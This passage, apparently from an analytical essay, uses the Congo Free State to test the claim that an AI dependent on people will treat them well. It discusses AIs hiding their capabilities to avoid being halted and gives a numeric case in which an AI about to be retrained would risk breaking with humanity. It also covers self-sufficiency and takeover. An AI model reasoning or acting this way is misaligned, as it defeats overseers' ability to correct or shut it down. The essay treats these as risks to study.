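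A single patient planner could still avoid much of the kind of waste seen in the Congo. If an AI ran its operations through copies of itself that all worked towards the same goal, no local manager would ruin a district for a commission, and nobody would profit from cutting off a woman's hand to steal her copper rings. But an AI that relied on human guards would have the same trouble controlling them as Abir had with its sentries.

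### Rivals and outsiders

Several competing AIs could be better or worse for people than one. In Thompson's model, people who can flee to a rival lose less, because the local AI takes less from them so that they will stay. Evidence from the Kwango river supports this, since people on the Free State's side could get a much better price for their rubber in Angola.

Competition did not help rubber gatherers in the Putumayo, where rival traders raided each other for gatherers instead of offering them better terms. Competition helps people only if they can choose whom to work for. Mohseni adds that rivalry among AIs cannot raise people's share above what their cooperation is worth, and that this value falls to nothing as the AIs become independent of people.

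Rival AIs may also use people up faster, much as competing gatherers used up the vines. If several AIs relied on the same engineers or the same power grid, each might push them too hard, since it would get the whole benefit and bear only part of the damage. An AI in a race with others would also have less reason to think about the next ten years.

Leopold finally lost the colony because of pressure from people he did not control. An AI of limited power would face many such outsiders, including courts, foreign governments and its own developers. A single AI that dominated the world would face none, unless its human or artificial subjects could act together against it.

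Mohseni treats this kind of pressure as a second source of leverage, besides people's usefulness. In his model, the two together have to exceed the share people need to be as well off as before. But he measures the damage people could do as a fraction of what the AI can produce. If the AI's output grows tenfold and the damage people can do stays the same, that part of their leverage shrinks to a tenth.

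### People begin with the power

For now, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and switch off, whereas no Congolese village could decide which rubber company kept operating. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds that this sort of choice can make dependence work as Butler hoped. If AI systems sometimes fail and need people to restore them, and people restore the ones that have behaved well, good behavior helps a system survive. This works only as long as people can tell which systems have behaved well, and the effect weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves.

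The difference from the Congo is large, though not absolute. In 1885 Leopold had a handful of agents among millions of people, and local chiefs could have shut most of his stations. He gained power gradually, and he kept his promise of free trade only until he controlled the state and needed the money. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expects a deal with an AI determined to preserve itself to likewise last only until the AI can take over.

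People could respond by stopping the development of more independent AI while they still had the power. Mohseni points out that they would first have to know how capable the AI was. If people would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whatever its goals. This weakens AI Impacts' reassurance that people would notice an AI learning to do without them. An AI would still find it hard to hide a chip factory, but it could more easily hide how well it could run one.

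The power to switch off or retrain an AI can also make its dependence on people a weaker restraint. Suppose an AI would achieve 30 units of its goal by cooperating indefinitely, 100 by breaking with humanity and keeping its machines running, and nothing if it tried to break away and failed. It would then need at least a 30 per cent chance of success for a break to be worthwhile. If its developers were about to retrain it to want something else, cooperation might achieve nothing for its present goal, and even a 5 per cent chance would be better. The AI Impacts essay calls it an unacceptable gamble to kill everyone without first testing the skills needed to survive, which is true for an AI that can safely keep pursuing its goal but may not be for one that is about to be retrained.

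The AI could break with people before it was self-sufficient if it was confident of learning the remaining skills before its stock of chips wore out. With chips that last five to seven years, and much less demand for electricity from everyone else, it might have some time to learn. But a power grid can fail much sooner than a chip, so its time would be limited by whichever part needed repair first. An AI might also accept partial retraining that left it with some of what it wanted, rather than take a very poor chance of getting everything.

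An AI that became self-sufficient would have no reason to force people to work, but people would also lose the protection that its dependence gave them. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues, in Mohseni's account, that an AI which no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This has some support in the Abir concession, where villagers suffered because they lived where the rubber was, and the state eventually abolished the rubber tax after the vines were gone. In California, however, killing increased after employers no longer needed Native workers, because the newcomers wanted the land. Mohseni agrees that people could keep what they have if the AI wants none of it, but a system with open-ended goals could find a use for the same land, energy and materials.

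### How much can one colony prove?

An AI does not want palaces, as Leopold did, and it would not share the fear and isolation of the men at the rubber posts, although it might pick up prejudices from human writing. Its goals come from training, which may succeed in making it care about people. Leopold's methods also depended on conditions in the Congo, such as wild rubber vines, cheap guards and villages without a common government. The history of one colony is not enough to estimate how likely an AI is to behave badly.

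Anyone who argues that an AI will treat people well because it needs them assumes, usually without saying so, that whoever needs people treats them well. The Congo Free State is a clear exception, and one exception is enough to disprove a general rule, even if it doesn't resemble an AI in other respects. We also can't dismiss Leopold as irrational, since the system made him and his investors rich.

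The Congo does not refute more careful claims. It could still be true that a ruler who needs people will usually treat them better than one who doesn't, and the milder rubber trade in the Gold Coast and Angola may even support this. The Congo is also famous because it was so terrible, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a typical result of dependence.

A defender can also add the missing conditions and say that an AI will treat people well if it needs their careful work, can't replace them, plans far ahead and can't easily force them to work. This is a much better argument, but each condition needs its own evidence, and several could stop holding as AI improves, even before it becomes self-sufficient.

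The hopeful side also relies on analogies, and they have the same limits. *The AI apocalypse myth* says that AIs would be as silly to destroy humanity as humans would be to eradicate the mitochondria that supply their cells with energy. Mohseni answers with *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. He also mentions American horses and mules, whose numbers fell steeply after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Farmers had depended on those animals for far longer than Leopold depended on the Congolese.
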